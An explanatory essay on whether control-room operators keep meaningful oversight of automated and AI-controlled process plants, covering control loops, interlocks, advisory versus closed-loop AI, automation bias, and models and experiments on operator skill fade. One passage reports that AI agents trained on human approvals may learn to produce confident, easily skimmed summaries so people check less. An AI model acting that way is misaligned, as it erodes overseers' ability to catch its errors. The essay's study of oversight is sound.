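# Whether human supervisors keep meaningful oversight of automated industrial control

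## What a supervisor of an automated plant does

Industrial process control keeps the temperatures, pressures, flows and levels in a plant where its owner wants them. In power stations, chemical plants, water works and pipelines, automatic controllers do most of this work, and a small crew watches them from a control room. An operator watches the process and can intervene in it. Until recently, operators supervised equipment that followed rules an engineer had written. Some owners now add AI controllers, which have learned their behaviour from data or simulation and set valves, pumps or the targets that other controllers follow. Owners still expect the operator to step in when something goes wrong.

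### From sensor to valve

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates two liquids by their boiling points. A reboiler at the bottom boils the mixture, vapour rises through a stack of trays, and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. A pump returns some of that liquid to the column as reflux, and the rest leaves as product. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a public simulation of such a column fed by a chemical reactor. The reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and the ten-tray column purifies about four tonnes of acetone an hour. No such plant exists, and they altered the chemistry so the reaction would run at mild temperatures. But the control equipment follows conventional industrial principles, and the paper gives its settings in full.

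Take the pressure at the top of the column. A sensor measures it, and a controller compares the reading with a setpoint, or target, of 1.0 bar. If the pressure is too high, the controller opens the cooling-water valve on the condenser, more vapour condenses, and the pressure falls. This is feedback control. The simulated plant uses a common type, the proportional-integral controller, which recalculates the valve position once a minute:

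*u = b + K·e + I*

Here *e* is the gap between setpoint and reading, *K* is the gain, *b* is the valve's usual position and *I* is a running total of past gaps. With this loop's gain, a pressure 0.01 bar too high opens the valve by 4.5 percentage points at once. If the gap persists, the running total adds the same amount again about every twelve minutes.

The loop controls the pressure well enough to hide a fault. When the simulated cooling water became 3 °C warmer, the pressure strayed by at most 0.011 bar, which an operator would hardly notice. The evidence was in the valve position, which moved from about 60 to 69 per cent open. A slowly fouling condenser would look much the same until the valve was fully open.

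The plant has eight such loops, and they interact, since heat added at the bottom changes the vapour at the top. Many plants therefore put a layer of advanced process control above the simple loops, usually model predictive control (MPC). A computer uses a mathematical model of the process to predict how several measurements would respond to different combinations of adjustments, then picks the combination that best meets the control objectives. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) compared MPC with the simple loops on a standard simulated column with 40 stages. Near the normal operating point, MPC had a total error of 0.122 over five scenarios, compared with 0.836 for the simple loops. No single MPC tuning did well both near that point and far from it. Some plants add an optimiser on top, which works out the most profitable setpoints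 and passes them down. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes this as a hierarchy in which each layer has its own time scale and the lowest acts within seconds.

The operator monitors and controls all of this through the distributed control system (DCS), a network of computers and screens. The operator can use it to change a setpoint, start a pump, or switch a loop to manual and move the valve directly. The DCS also displays alarms. The simulated plant has 22 of them, and each becomes active when a reading crosses a limit. One broken pump can set off several at once. Acknowledging an alarm does not change anything in the process.

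Interlocks are automatic protections, separate from normal control, that block an action or shut equipment down at a set limit. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, classes equipment as safety-related if it significantly reduces the risk of a hazard or has to act to keep the plant in a safe state. If the pressure in the simulated column reaches 1.35 bar, an interlock stops the feed, the reactor's heating and outflow, and the reboiler's steam, and fully opens the cooling water. It stays active until the pressure drops below 1.28 bar and someone requests a reset. However, an interlock cannot repair damaged equipment. If damage prevents the reactor's hydrogen vent from opening more than a fifth of the way, a command to open it fully will open it only that far.

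### Where an AI controller sits

A supervisor usually has authority over the ordinary control loops but not over the interlocks. In the order Vyas and Mercangöz describe, a loop requests a valve position, and a supervisor, human or AI, may change the setpoint or start a standby pump. An active interlock overrides both, and the state of the equipment then determines what the process receives. In Rosenthal's design, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes two purity setpoints every five minutes but does not control the valves directly. A learned model can also replace an entire control layer, as *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* explains for the optimiser and the model predictive controller (MPC).

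Many industrial AI systems do not control anything. The American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued guidance with seven other national agencies, which lists predicting equipment failures and advising operators among the uses of industrial AI. The agencies also write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

A supervisor needs to know what the process is doing as well as where the AI sits, because the same AI controller may be better or much worse than the equipment it replaced, depending on the task. When Rosenthal's LLM had to bring a column to a target away from normal operation, its error was little more than a third of that of model predictive control (MPC). When it had to hold the column steady against a disturbance, its error was about ten times larger than MPC's. A second LLM also did poorly at holding the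 column steady, and it did not properly confirm the good result on reaching a target. These results come from one simulated column, so the ratios may not hold for other plants.

### Four kinds of work

During normal operation, the operator follows trends, adjusts production targets, answers alarms and talks to colleagues out in the plant, and little of this work involves moving a valve.

Start-up is mostly manual because the column is cold and the controllers are tuned for steady operation. The operator fills, heats and balances the column, then switches the loops to automatic one by one. Each controller has to start from the valve position the operator left, or the valve jumps. Rosenthal tuned the simple loops at one operating point and found that the tuning did not work at feed rates 20 per cent higher or lower, and start-up conditions are much further from that point.

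In a disturbance, the operator has to interpret the alarms, find the likely cause, weigh the possible remedies and act before an interlock stops the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 fault scenarios in which nobody intervened, and 18 ended in a plant stop. They chose the faults for a test, so the result doesn't estimate how often real plants stop. It does show that someone has to act, for example by starting the spare pump, when an upset is too large for the control loops but has not yet reached the interlock limits. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz examined would have kept the plant running, and letting it trip would not have been an operator error.

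In an emergency, the interlocks have usually acted before the operator does. The operator checks that the valves actually moved, brings the rest of the plant to a safe state and directs the people outside. In *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Brabazon and Conlin (2001) say someone else should summon the emergency services so that operators can concentrate on the plant. In its own guidance, HSE asks for training in upset, emergency and maintenance conditions and adds that these rarer events may need more rigorous preparation than daily running.

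### Advisory mode and closed-loop control

An owner can connect the same AI to the column in two ways. In advisory mode, the AI recommends an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. In closed-loop control, the AI acts on the process directly, without a person approving each action. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) makes the same distinction for critical infrastructure. A system with a human "in the loop" waits for approval before it acts, while one with a human "on the loop" runs on its own with someone ready to override it.

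Suppose the AI calculates a lower setpoint for the temperature at the top of the column. In advisory mode, the operator sees the proposed setpoint before it takes effect and can compare it with the trends. It is not applied unless the operator accepts it. In closed-loop control, the new setpoint is already in force when it appears on the screen. The operator can see how the process responds and any reasons the designer chose to display, but has to switch the AI off, take the loop to manual or trip the plant to stop the change. If the operator isn't paying attention, the change stays in force. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want every such system to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation.

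A fallback gives the operator more work. In a design like Rosenthal's, switching off the LLM would leave the column with the last setpoints it received, good or bad, and the operator would have to choose better ones. If the fallback is manual control, the operator also has to set the valve positions.

Advisory mode still carries risks. An operator who has approved hundreds of sound recommendations may stop checking them, and requiring approval does not help when the AI fails to make a recommendation it should have made. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use the phrase "a veneer of human oversight" for jobs in which a person merely approves what a computer has already decided.

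### Oversight, control and the five conditions

Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight, which regulations tend to conflate. They define control as operational, setting limits in advance or acting in real time to prevent a failure. Oversight takes place after the event or at the level of policy and management, to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. They also allow for active oversight, in which a person monitors a running system and triggers a control when needed. On the column, the interlock at 1.35 bar and an operator's adjustment of the reflux are both control, while a monthly review of the AI controller's log is oversight. An operator scanning the screens for trouble is doing active oversight, which becomes control when the operator changes a setpoint.

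Whether someone counts as an overseer depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood acknowledge this with the example of a quality inspector on an automated production line, who may count as an outside overseer or as part of the line. In either case, their practical point holds that oversight prevents a failure only if it leads to some form of control. Even excellent monthly reviews don't protect a plant's owner from a leak that happens between them. Meaningful oversight of a running plant must include both noticing faults and correcting them.

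Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The least demanding form of oversight is taking over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Catching the AI's errors while it runs is harder. The hardest is relying on the AI only when that is warranted, so that person and AI together do better than either would alone. Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions: the relevant information is available; the overseer detects it, interprets it correctly and is able to act; and a workable intervention exists. They tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, where it helped to expose gaps in the planned oversight. They did not measure whether arrangements that satisfy it prevent more harm.

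For a control room, the requirements for oversight can usefully be divided into information, understanding, time, authority and skill. Time is listed separately because the process limits how long a supervisor has to act. Gaube and colleagues group authority and skill under capability, but they are separate here because an owner can grant authority in an afternoon, whereas skill takes longer to develop.

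Information means that a fault leaves a trace the operator can see. One fault in the simulated plant makes the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. The controller closes the hydrogen vent to bring the reading back to 3.0 bar, which drives the true pressure towards 4.2 bar and past an interlock at 4.0 bar. Meanwhile, the screen shows the pressure returning to normal. An assessor can check this condition by taking a list of plausible faults and asking which display would reveal each one, and whether that display relies on the same sensor as the controller. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration readings or their own senses.

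Understanding means that the operator can explain what the process is doing and where it is heading. Manheim and Homewood would include the system's inputs and outputs, its parts and their interactions, and its response to different kinds of change. An assessor can test this by stopping a simulator during a fault, blanking the screens, and asking the operator what caused the fault and what state the column will be in ten minutes later. An operator supervising an AI controller also has to interpret its records. Rosenthal added a safety gate that simulates each of the controller's proposals 30 minutes ahead and blocks any that would break one of nine limits. In the main statistical test, 534 of 590 interventions arose because the product specification sat exactly on a safety limit. The gate corrected 318 harmful proposals, but an operator who took every block as a sign of danger would often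 be wrong.

Time is the condition we can come closest to settling with arithmetic. Brabazon and Conlin ask whether an operator's longest absence from the control room exceeds the shortest time in which a fault becomes unrecoverable. The simulated plant shows how much the time before a fault becomes unrecoverable can vary. One fault drains 100 kilomoles an hour (a kilomole is a chemist's measure of quantity) from the drum below the condenser. If the level controller shuts off the product flow to compensate and the other flows keep their normal rates, the drum has a net loss of about 27 kilomoles an hour. From the highest permitted level setpoint, the drum would take a little over an hour to reach the low-level interlock. From the lowest, it would take about twelve minutes, which is too short for an operator who needs a quarter of an hour to find the leak.

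Authority means permission to act and a reasonable expectation of not suffering for it. An assessor can look up the access rights in the DCS and the written rules on who may switch the AI off or trip the plant, but the shift records are better evidence. If no operator has ever used the permission, or if the last one to use it had to justify the lost production for a month, the rule is a poor guide to what will happen next time. Brabazon and Conlin have a separate scale for operators' willingness to begin recovery from a major hazard.

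Skill means being able to run the process, and a scored exercise with the automation off tests it directly. Brabazon and Conlin's training scale gives credit for regular practice on major hazards and for requiring anyone who covers for the regular operators to spend a minimum time in the control room each month. HSE's *Human factors* guidance still lists the method as essential for judging changes in staffing, and the Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* extends it to automated plant. However, the method grades the owner's arrangements, so a plant could score well even if the operator on duty one night could not bring the column back under control.

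Some of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and cannot fully put into words or procedures. An operator may recognise from the way a level wanders that a tray is flooding but be unable to state the rule, so a written examination will not measure this knowledge.

A supervisor's licence or certificate counts as lapsed here if it has expired, become inactive, or covers equipment the plant has since replaced. Someone who qualified on a panel of pneumatic instruments and now works at a distributed control system (DCS) has a lapsed certification, even if the certificate hasn't expired. That person may still have the skill, but nobody has confirmed it recently. Even a current certificate shows only that the holder passed a test, which may not have included a faulty AI controller.

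An inspector can check much about a supervisor's information, time and formal authority with documents, screens and a stopwatch. Assessing understanding and skill requires evidence that the particular person can detect and correct a fault when the automation is off or wrong. If the automation switches off, an alarm usually sounds, and the operator then has to control the column. If it is wrong but still running, the operator has to notice the fault without help, perhaps despite a plausible explanation on the screen, before correcting it. Someone could manage one situation and fail at the other, so a good result in a test of one does not show competence in both.

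## Theories of how automation weakens its supervisor

An operator who could run a column by hand when they qualified may be unable to ten years later, and automation may be part of the reason. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about process plants in *Ironies of Automation*, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the paper four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, recalls that managers, designers and regulators had responded to the accident by calling for systems without operators, because operators make errors.

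### Bainbridge's argument

According to Bainbridge, designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible. But designers also make mistakes, which remain in the plant. They also leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. In some plants, the computer handles steady running and shutdown, while the operator handles start-up and abnormal conditions.

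An operator supervising automation has to watch it and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can. Experienced operators have a feel for how far to move a valve and when, so they can bring a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments. Inexperienced operators overshoot, and the process swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that this feel fades most without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching screens may control the process no better than a beginner.

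An operator who is out of practice has to make an adjustment and wait to see what it does. If the pressure then moves in an unexpected direction, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a broken valve or the operator's own misjudgement. Correcting misjudgements adds to the work. Because the operator takes over when something in the plant has already gone wrong, the job requires unusual actions and more skill than usual, even though lack of practice has reduced the operator's skill.

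Diagnosis suffers in the same way. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the result, so Bainbridge expected operators to retain little from classroom teaching alone. She worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running the process by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. Most of those earlier operators have probably retired, since one who was 25 when she wrote would be 68 now.

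The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over from a computer immediately doesn't get this time, however well trained they are.

Laboratory work going back to 1950 has shown that even highly motivated people stop watching effectively after about half an hour if little happens. Plants therefore need alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault, as the simulated column's pressure loop hid the effect of the warmer cooling water.

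Bainbridge's most radical claim is that monitoring a computer's decisions is "an impossible task" for the operator. The owner installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't recheck each decision as it happens. If human judgement isn't good enough for the task, it is also a poor basis for overruling the computer. This claim goes too far for much of what an operator watches. Nobody in the control room can redo the calculations of a model predictive controller, but an operator can see that a valve has been creeping open for a week or that two pressure gauges disagree. However, these checks catch a bad decision only after it has produced a bad result, which may take hours.

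In what she calls perhaps the final irony, the plants that rarely need operators to step in may need to spend the most on training, because their operators don't get the practice that frequent alarms provide.

Bainbridge's paper contains no new measurements. She argues from other people's experiments and from anecdotes, including one about a plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. She doesn't estimate how fast skill fades or how much practice would keep it. Strauch, who had retired from America's National Transportation Safety Board, argued that the problems she described remained unresolved, and found 1,800 scholarly works citing the paper by late 2016. That count shows that people found the idea useful, but it doesn't establish that each step of her argument is true.

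### Three failures that look alike

Bainbridge's steps describe different weaknesses, and an owner who confuses them will pay for the wrong remedy. In the earlier example, where a faulty pressure sensor makes the simulated plant's controller close the hydrogen vent, three operators could fail for different reasons and the log would show the same trip. One has been dealing with a pump elsewhere and doesn't know the vent has moved. Another sees it close and thinks it odd, but leaves it alone because the controller has always been right. A third works out that the sensor is wrong and switches the loop to manual, but handles the vent so clumsily that the plant trips anyway.

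Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that losing track of the process, deferring to the machine and losing skill are separate problems. Kaber and Endsley (1997) had drawn similar distinctions for process control in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. An operator can defer to an aid that gives wrong advice or to one that gives no advice when it should, a distinction Wickens, Clegg and colleagues draw in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*.

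These problems can make one another worse. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. An operator who stops checking the screens for that reason soon loses track of the process. Without knowing its state, the operator cannot judge the controller's actions and has little choice but to defer to them.

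An operator who has lost track of the process needs help during the shift itself, such as a display that puts valve positions next to the readings, a proper handover, and enough time to look around before acting. Operators can't learn what the column is doing now from a refresher course they took months ago. Kaber and Endsley propose leaving the operator part of the live work. They tested ten ways of dividing a task between person and computer on 30 students, who had to clear coloured boxes from a screen. The students cleared the most boxes when they did the planning themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. However, ten-minute trials of a game are weak evidence about a night shift. When a process fails within seconds, Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the plant should not be built.

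Practising manual control does little for an operator who defers to the automation, since that operator may already know how to run the plant. Gan and Gan, citing Parasuraman and Manzey's review, report that experts defer too, and that neither training nor instructions have prevented it. Changing the conditions in which people decide looks more promising. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest having people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. That could work in advisory mode but not in closed-loop control.

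Mitchell and colleagues also suggest inserting known errors into the AI's output to see whether people catch them. Bainbridge had warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Inserted errors could also be dangerous in a running plant. An owner would do better to use them in simulator sessions, although operators who expect a test may be more alert than usual.

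To counter the loss of skill, Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator if the owner rejects that idea. A crude simulator can teach how the process generally behaves, and simple pictures of the panel are enough to teach operators to recognize some faults that appear as a fixed pattern. Fast reactions require practice on an accurate simulator, and faults that appear as changes over time require a simulator that reproduces those changes. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she would prepare operators for those by teaching general problem-solving methods.

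### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

Gan and Gan (an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research) model only the loss of skill. In their model, an organisation has people and an automatic checker looking for the same errors. The checker sometimes stops working, and the organisation decides each period how much practice and training to pay for. The nearest equivalent in a plant is a fault-detection system running alongside the operators. An AI controller that sets valves isn't a checker, although operators may take its steady trends as a sign that all is well.

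The model uses signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Evidence about a fault is noisy, so a healthy plant sometimes looks faulty and a faulty one sometimes looks healthy. Imagine two overlapping bell curves, one for how healthy cases look and one for how faulty cases look. The distance between their centres, in units of their spread, is the sensitivity, *d′*. People also need a threshold for raising the alarm, and the rate of false alarms they will tolerate determines where it lies. In slightly simplified notation, Gan and Gan's formula for the share of faults detected is

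*detection = Φ(d′ − a)*, with *d′² = B + S + C*

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and *a* is the threshold, which is 1.645 if the organisation accepts false alarms in 5 per cent of healthy cases. *B* is the evidence available to people without special training, *S* is what human skill adds, and *C* is what the checker adds, which is zero when the checker is out of action.

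Extra staff skill improves detection less when the checker already catches nearly everything. With *B* at 0.25, the value Gan and Gan use, raising the staff's skill from 1 to 2 increases detection from 30 to 44 per cent if there is no checker. With a weak checker (*C* = 2.25), detection rises from 59 to 68 per cent. With a strong one (*C* = 16), it rises from 99.4 to 99.6 per cent, so an organisation that pays for the extra skill gains only about 0.2 percentage points while the checker is working.

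Gan and Gan then simulate an organisation that bears the full cost of every missed error and knows that skill fades. It loses 15 per cent of its skill each period. The checker is out of action a fifth of the time, usually for several periods in a row. The table shows the results for three checkers of different quality when each fails after working for a long time. The parameters are invented, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism rather than measure anyone's performance.

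| Automatic checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

An organisation with the most informative checker keeps a little dedicated training and no routine practice. When the checker first fails, the organisation's staff detect only somewhat more errors than people with no special training, who would detect 12.6 per cent. The gap between the organisations then narrows, because retraining starts at once. However, Gan and Gan don't fix the length of a period, and an operator whose column will trip within the hour can't wait for retraining.

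Nobody in this organisation has been careless. During interruptions, it misses 41.3 per cent of errors if it has the best checker and 23.0 per cent if it has the worst. The best checker is still worth having, because over a long history the organisation misses 8.8 per cent of errors with it and 15.0 per cent with the worst. But these averages assume that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker works. In a plant, one broken sensor could both disable the checker and cause an upset, and an owner who had assumed equal rates would have kept too little skill in reserve.

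The pattern of failures also affects when training looks worthwhile. If interruptions came at random, the first unit of skill would be worth 2.46 to the organisation in every period, in the model's units of cost. When interruptions come in long spells, it is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. The organisation therefore has the least reason to train people just before it needs them.

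An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30 per cent of the harm detects 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 per cent if it bears all the harm. The owner of a chemical plant may bear only part of the harm, since a toxic release also affects the neighbours.

A rule could require staff to be able to detect half of all errors without the checker at any time. In the simulation, this adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15 per cent with the strongest. Staff can also detect more errors, without any more skill, by accepting more false alarms. With the strongest checker, staff who tolerate false alarms in 20 per cent of healthy cases instead of 5 detect 50.6 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5. In a control room, that would mean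 telling operators to trip the plant on weaker suspicion while the fault-detection system is down, and accepting the lost production.

Gan and Gan's central result holds only if human skill and the checker can substitute for each other. Some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, and improving them would raise the return on skill. Even in the model, skill and the checker can reinforce each other when the organisation tolerates false alarms in fewer than about 2.28 per cent of healthy cases. The threshold for action is then so strict that weak evidence rarely meets it, and a little more skill brings the evidence closer. An owner who is especially keen to avoid unnecessary shutdowns might set such a limit. But the exception applies only while the detection rate is below one half, so it wouldn't protect skill in a plant whose checker already finds most faults without expert help.

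*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models an employer whose AI outperforms its workers. In the version with a single employer, workers' skill matters only when the AI fails. The model separates the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). Greater reliability reduces the need for a human fallback, but greater capability alone does not, because the AI still fails as often. Yet workers build skill best with a system that mostly works and occasionally fails, so the employer may involve them most when reliability is moderate.

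Which model fits a plant depends on the operator's job. An operator who watches trends all shift adds evidence while the automation works, as in Gan and Gan's model. A technician on call at home is closer to the fallback worker in Singh and colleagues' model, and a more capable AI would not by itself make that technician's skill less valuable.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

Gan and Gan calculate how an owner's promise to retrain staff if the automation fails can leave a gap before the training takes effect. Suppose the staff need a skill of at least 1 to meet their detection target without the automated checker. They lose a tenth of their skill each period, and training that begins when the checker fails takes four periods to take effect. The staff must get through the current period and the next three with the skill they already have. If they start at exactly 1, their skill falls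 to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729, and they miss the target in the last three periods.

To have a skill of 1 left in the last of those periods, they need a starting stock *S* that survives three losses of a tenth:

*S × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1*, so *S = 1/0.9³ = 1/0.729 = 1.372*

The exponent is three rather than four because the staff have lost nothing when the first period begins. A stock of 1.372 then falls to 1.235, 1.111 and 1.000, and the new training counts from the following period. The reserve grows quickly with delay, and if training took eight periods to count, the same rule would require 1/0.9⁷, or 2.09. A trainee already due to add 0.2 in the next period would reduce the original 1.372 to about 1.15.

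Gan and Gan chose the loss of a tenth as an illustration, and real skill may not fade at a constant rate. The reserve of skill a plant needs also depends on how long the emergency lasts. If a plant had to run on manual control for months after losing its AI controller, its staff would need the larger reserve at the start, although working by hand would restore some skill. In a twelve-minute upset, nobody has time to lose or regain skill, so the requirement is just 1, but whoever is on shift has to meet it on any night.

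The calculation starts when someone recognises that the checker has failed. If a checker keeps running but misses faults, nobody knows to start retraining or to stop relying on it. Gan and Gan suggest regularly testing the checker on new cases with known answers to expose such failures. Their model covers finding a fault but not controlling the process afterwards, so an owner would need to measure hands-on skill separately.

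### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper is about AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. People who hand work to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence and question it. They also face more approval requests than they can study, so they begin to approve without paying close attention. If a developer treats those approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. People then check even less. The same could happen in a plant if a vendor retrained an advisory AI on the recommendations that operators accepted. A controller that learned only from process measurements would not create this feedback loop.

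The slogan is stronger than the evidence for it. Mitchell and colleagues rely heavily on studies of people using AI for tasks such as writing essays and code, and on developers' own accounts. Those studies don't separate the effect of overseeing from the effect of not practising. Suppose two operators watch an AI controller for the same number of hours, and one of them also practises on a simulator every week. If practice preserves skill, only the operator without the simulator should lose it. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept this, because they recommend regular exercises in which people do the underlying task without AI. Gaube and colleagues write more cautiously that AI use may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it. They list missing feedback as one cause, and an operator who accepts a recommendation may indeed never learn whether a different action would have worked better.

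One could object that the claim is too strong because deliberate practice can replace routine work. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation can preserve a skill without preserving every task through which people learned it. They cite a review of medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. They calculate future skill as the part of current skill that survives plus whatever practice and training add. If an operator at skill 1 loses a tenth of that skill per period, practice that adds 0.1 each period keeps the operator at 1, whether it takes place on the real column or on a simulator.

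Practice exercises work only if they build the skill the emergency will require. Routine work exposes operators to sticking valves, odd smells and other things that nobody would think to script into an exercise. Exercises therefore probably build skill in handling valves better than skill in recognizing unfamiliar faults. New operators are harder to train this way than experienced ones, because the exercises have to build skills they never had. Bainbridge's doubts about classroom teaching apply most strongly to new operators.

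The reply also assumes that someone will pay for simulator practice. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation with the best checker could keep its staff skilled but chooses not to, because the extra skill brings little benefit while the checker works. An owner who accepts that simulators work may still cut the sessions after several years without a failure. Whether practice replaces routine work in a plant therefore depends on budgets and rules as well as how people learn.

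Mitchell and colleagues could be right about attention even if they are wrong about skill and good, well-funded exercises can preserve it. An operator who passes every simulator test may still lose track of the column on a quiet night or defer to a controller that has been right for years.

Gan and Gan cite studies in which doctors and pilots who routinely used automation performed worse without it, but they say that none of the studies isolates the cause. To isolate it, they propose giving teams a checking tool in random order, separately choosing teams at random for extra training, and repeatedly testing everyone without the tool. If only the teams without extra training got worse, that would be good evidence that lost practice was the cause and that training could make up for it. If no team got worse, skill loss would be a smaller problem for that task than the theory suggests.

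Such an experiment would have to be large, because a test with 100 faulty and 100 healthy cases estimates *d′²* with a standard error of about 0.8, and the organisation with the intermediate checker would lose only 0.37 in a period without training. A plant with ten operators would probably have to pool its results with other plants, or wait several periods between tests, to tell a real decline from chance.

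## Tests of how control skills fade without practice

Researchers measure how fast a control skill fades by teaching people a task and testing them again after a period without practice. Frank and Kluge (2018) did this in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, using the start-up of a simulated plant. They chose start-up because operators don't do it routinely, so the skill may have faded by the time they need it. They ran three experiments at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, each with 80 engineering students who were new to the task.

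### A start-up after two weeks

The simulated plant separates waste water into clean water and gas. Students start it by setting valves, waiting for tanks to fill, and switching on a heater and a column. For example, they can heat a tank only once it holds more than 100 litres, and switch on the column only once the tank is hotter than 60 °C.

Each experiment used a different version of the task. In the fixed version, students had three minutes to complete 13 steps in a set order. In the branching version, the 13 steps led to one of two endings, depending on the temperatures of two heaters. In the parallel version, students carried out the 13 steps while watching a separate tank, and had to adjust a valve and a heater if its level went too high or too low. They had four minutes each for the branching and parallel versions. In all three versions, they also had to check the level of another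 tank every 50 seconds.

Training took two hours. The students explored the simulation twice, then started the plant four times with a manual and four times without one. Frank and Kluge took the best of the last four attempts as each student's trained level. They excluded 14 students who did not meet a minimum output. The remaining 226 were divided at random into four groups. A week after training, three groups had a refresher of about half an hour and the fourth had none. In the third week everyone started the plant again without help, and only the first attempt counted.

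The table gives the average number of mistakes in that attempt as a percentage of the maximum possible. The counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages and rounded.

| Refresher | Fixed version (maximum 15) | Branching version (maximum 19) | Parallel version (maximum 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% (4) | 35% (7) | 35% (7) |
| Skill test | 39% (6) | 60% (11) | 48% (10) |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42% (6) | 60% (11) | 43% (9) |
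| None | 53% (8) | 67% (13) | 64% (13) |

Students who had no refresher made more mistakes and produced less purified gas two weeks after training than at the end of it. In the fixed version, their mistakes rose from about two to eight (from 11 to 53 per cent of the maximum), and their output fell from 337 litres to 83. Output fell from 396 litres to 19 in the branching version and from 490 to 44 in the parallel version.

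These falls overstate how much the students forgot, because the trained level was the best of four attempts in a row and the later score came from a single attempt with no warm-up. A student whose results varied from one attempt to the next would seem to have lost skill. The comparison between groups doesn't have this problem, since Frank and Kluge measured every group the same way. In the fixed version, the group without a refresher had made the fewest mistakes at the end of training, so a difference in ability cannot explain why it did worst later.

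The students also neglected the tank they were supposed to check. In the parallel version, those without a refresher made on average 3.2 of the four checks at the end of training and 0.9 two weeks later, probably because they were too busy trying to remember the start-up. An operator who is out of practice could similarly miss a second fault while struggling with the first.

### Practice, testing and rehearsal

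Students in the practice group started the plant four times with the manual open. Those in the skill-test group had one chance to start it, alone with the experimenter, after reading that a small town depended on them for its water. Those in the symbolic-rehearsal group did computer exercises, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a written sequence, but never ran the plant.

Frank and Kluge predicted that practice would be the best refresher. Psychologists have often found that people remember material longer if they recall it than if they study it again, which would favor the skill test, but Frank and Kluge doubted that this testing effect would hold for a task like theirs. In the pooled results of all three experiments, students who had a refresher made fewer mistakes than those who had none, and those who practiced made fewer than those who took the skill test. A gap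 that large between practice and testing would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times. The skill test and rehearsal gave similar results.

The results are less consistent when the experiments are taken separately. The branching version was the only one in which practice led to significantly fewer mistakes than testing. In that version, the three refresher groups taken together did not do significantly better than the group with no refresher, on either mistakes or output. The tested students produced 160 litres on average and the practice group 106, a difference that could be due to chance. The rehearsal group produced less than one litre. Putting the steps in order on a computer evidently did little to help students run a start-up that could end in two ways. But each group had only about 20 students, and some in every group produced nothing, so a few successful start-ups could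 change an average a lot.

The practice group ran the plant four times in its refresher, while the skill-test group ran it once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of refresher from the effect of the amount. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same number of start-ups. Frank and Kluge conclude that a skill test might be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time. That may suit an owner with little simulator time, but in their results the skill-test group made more mistakes than the practice group.

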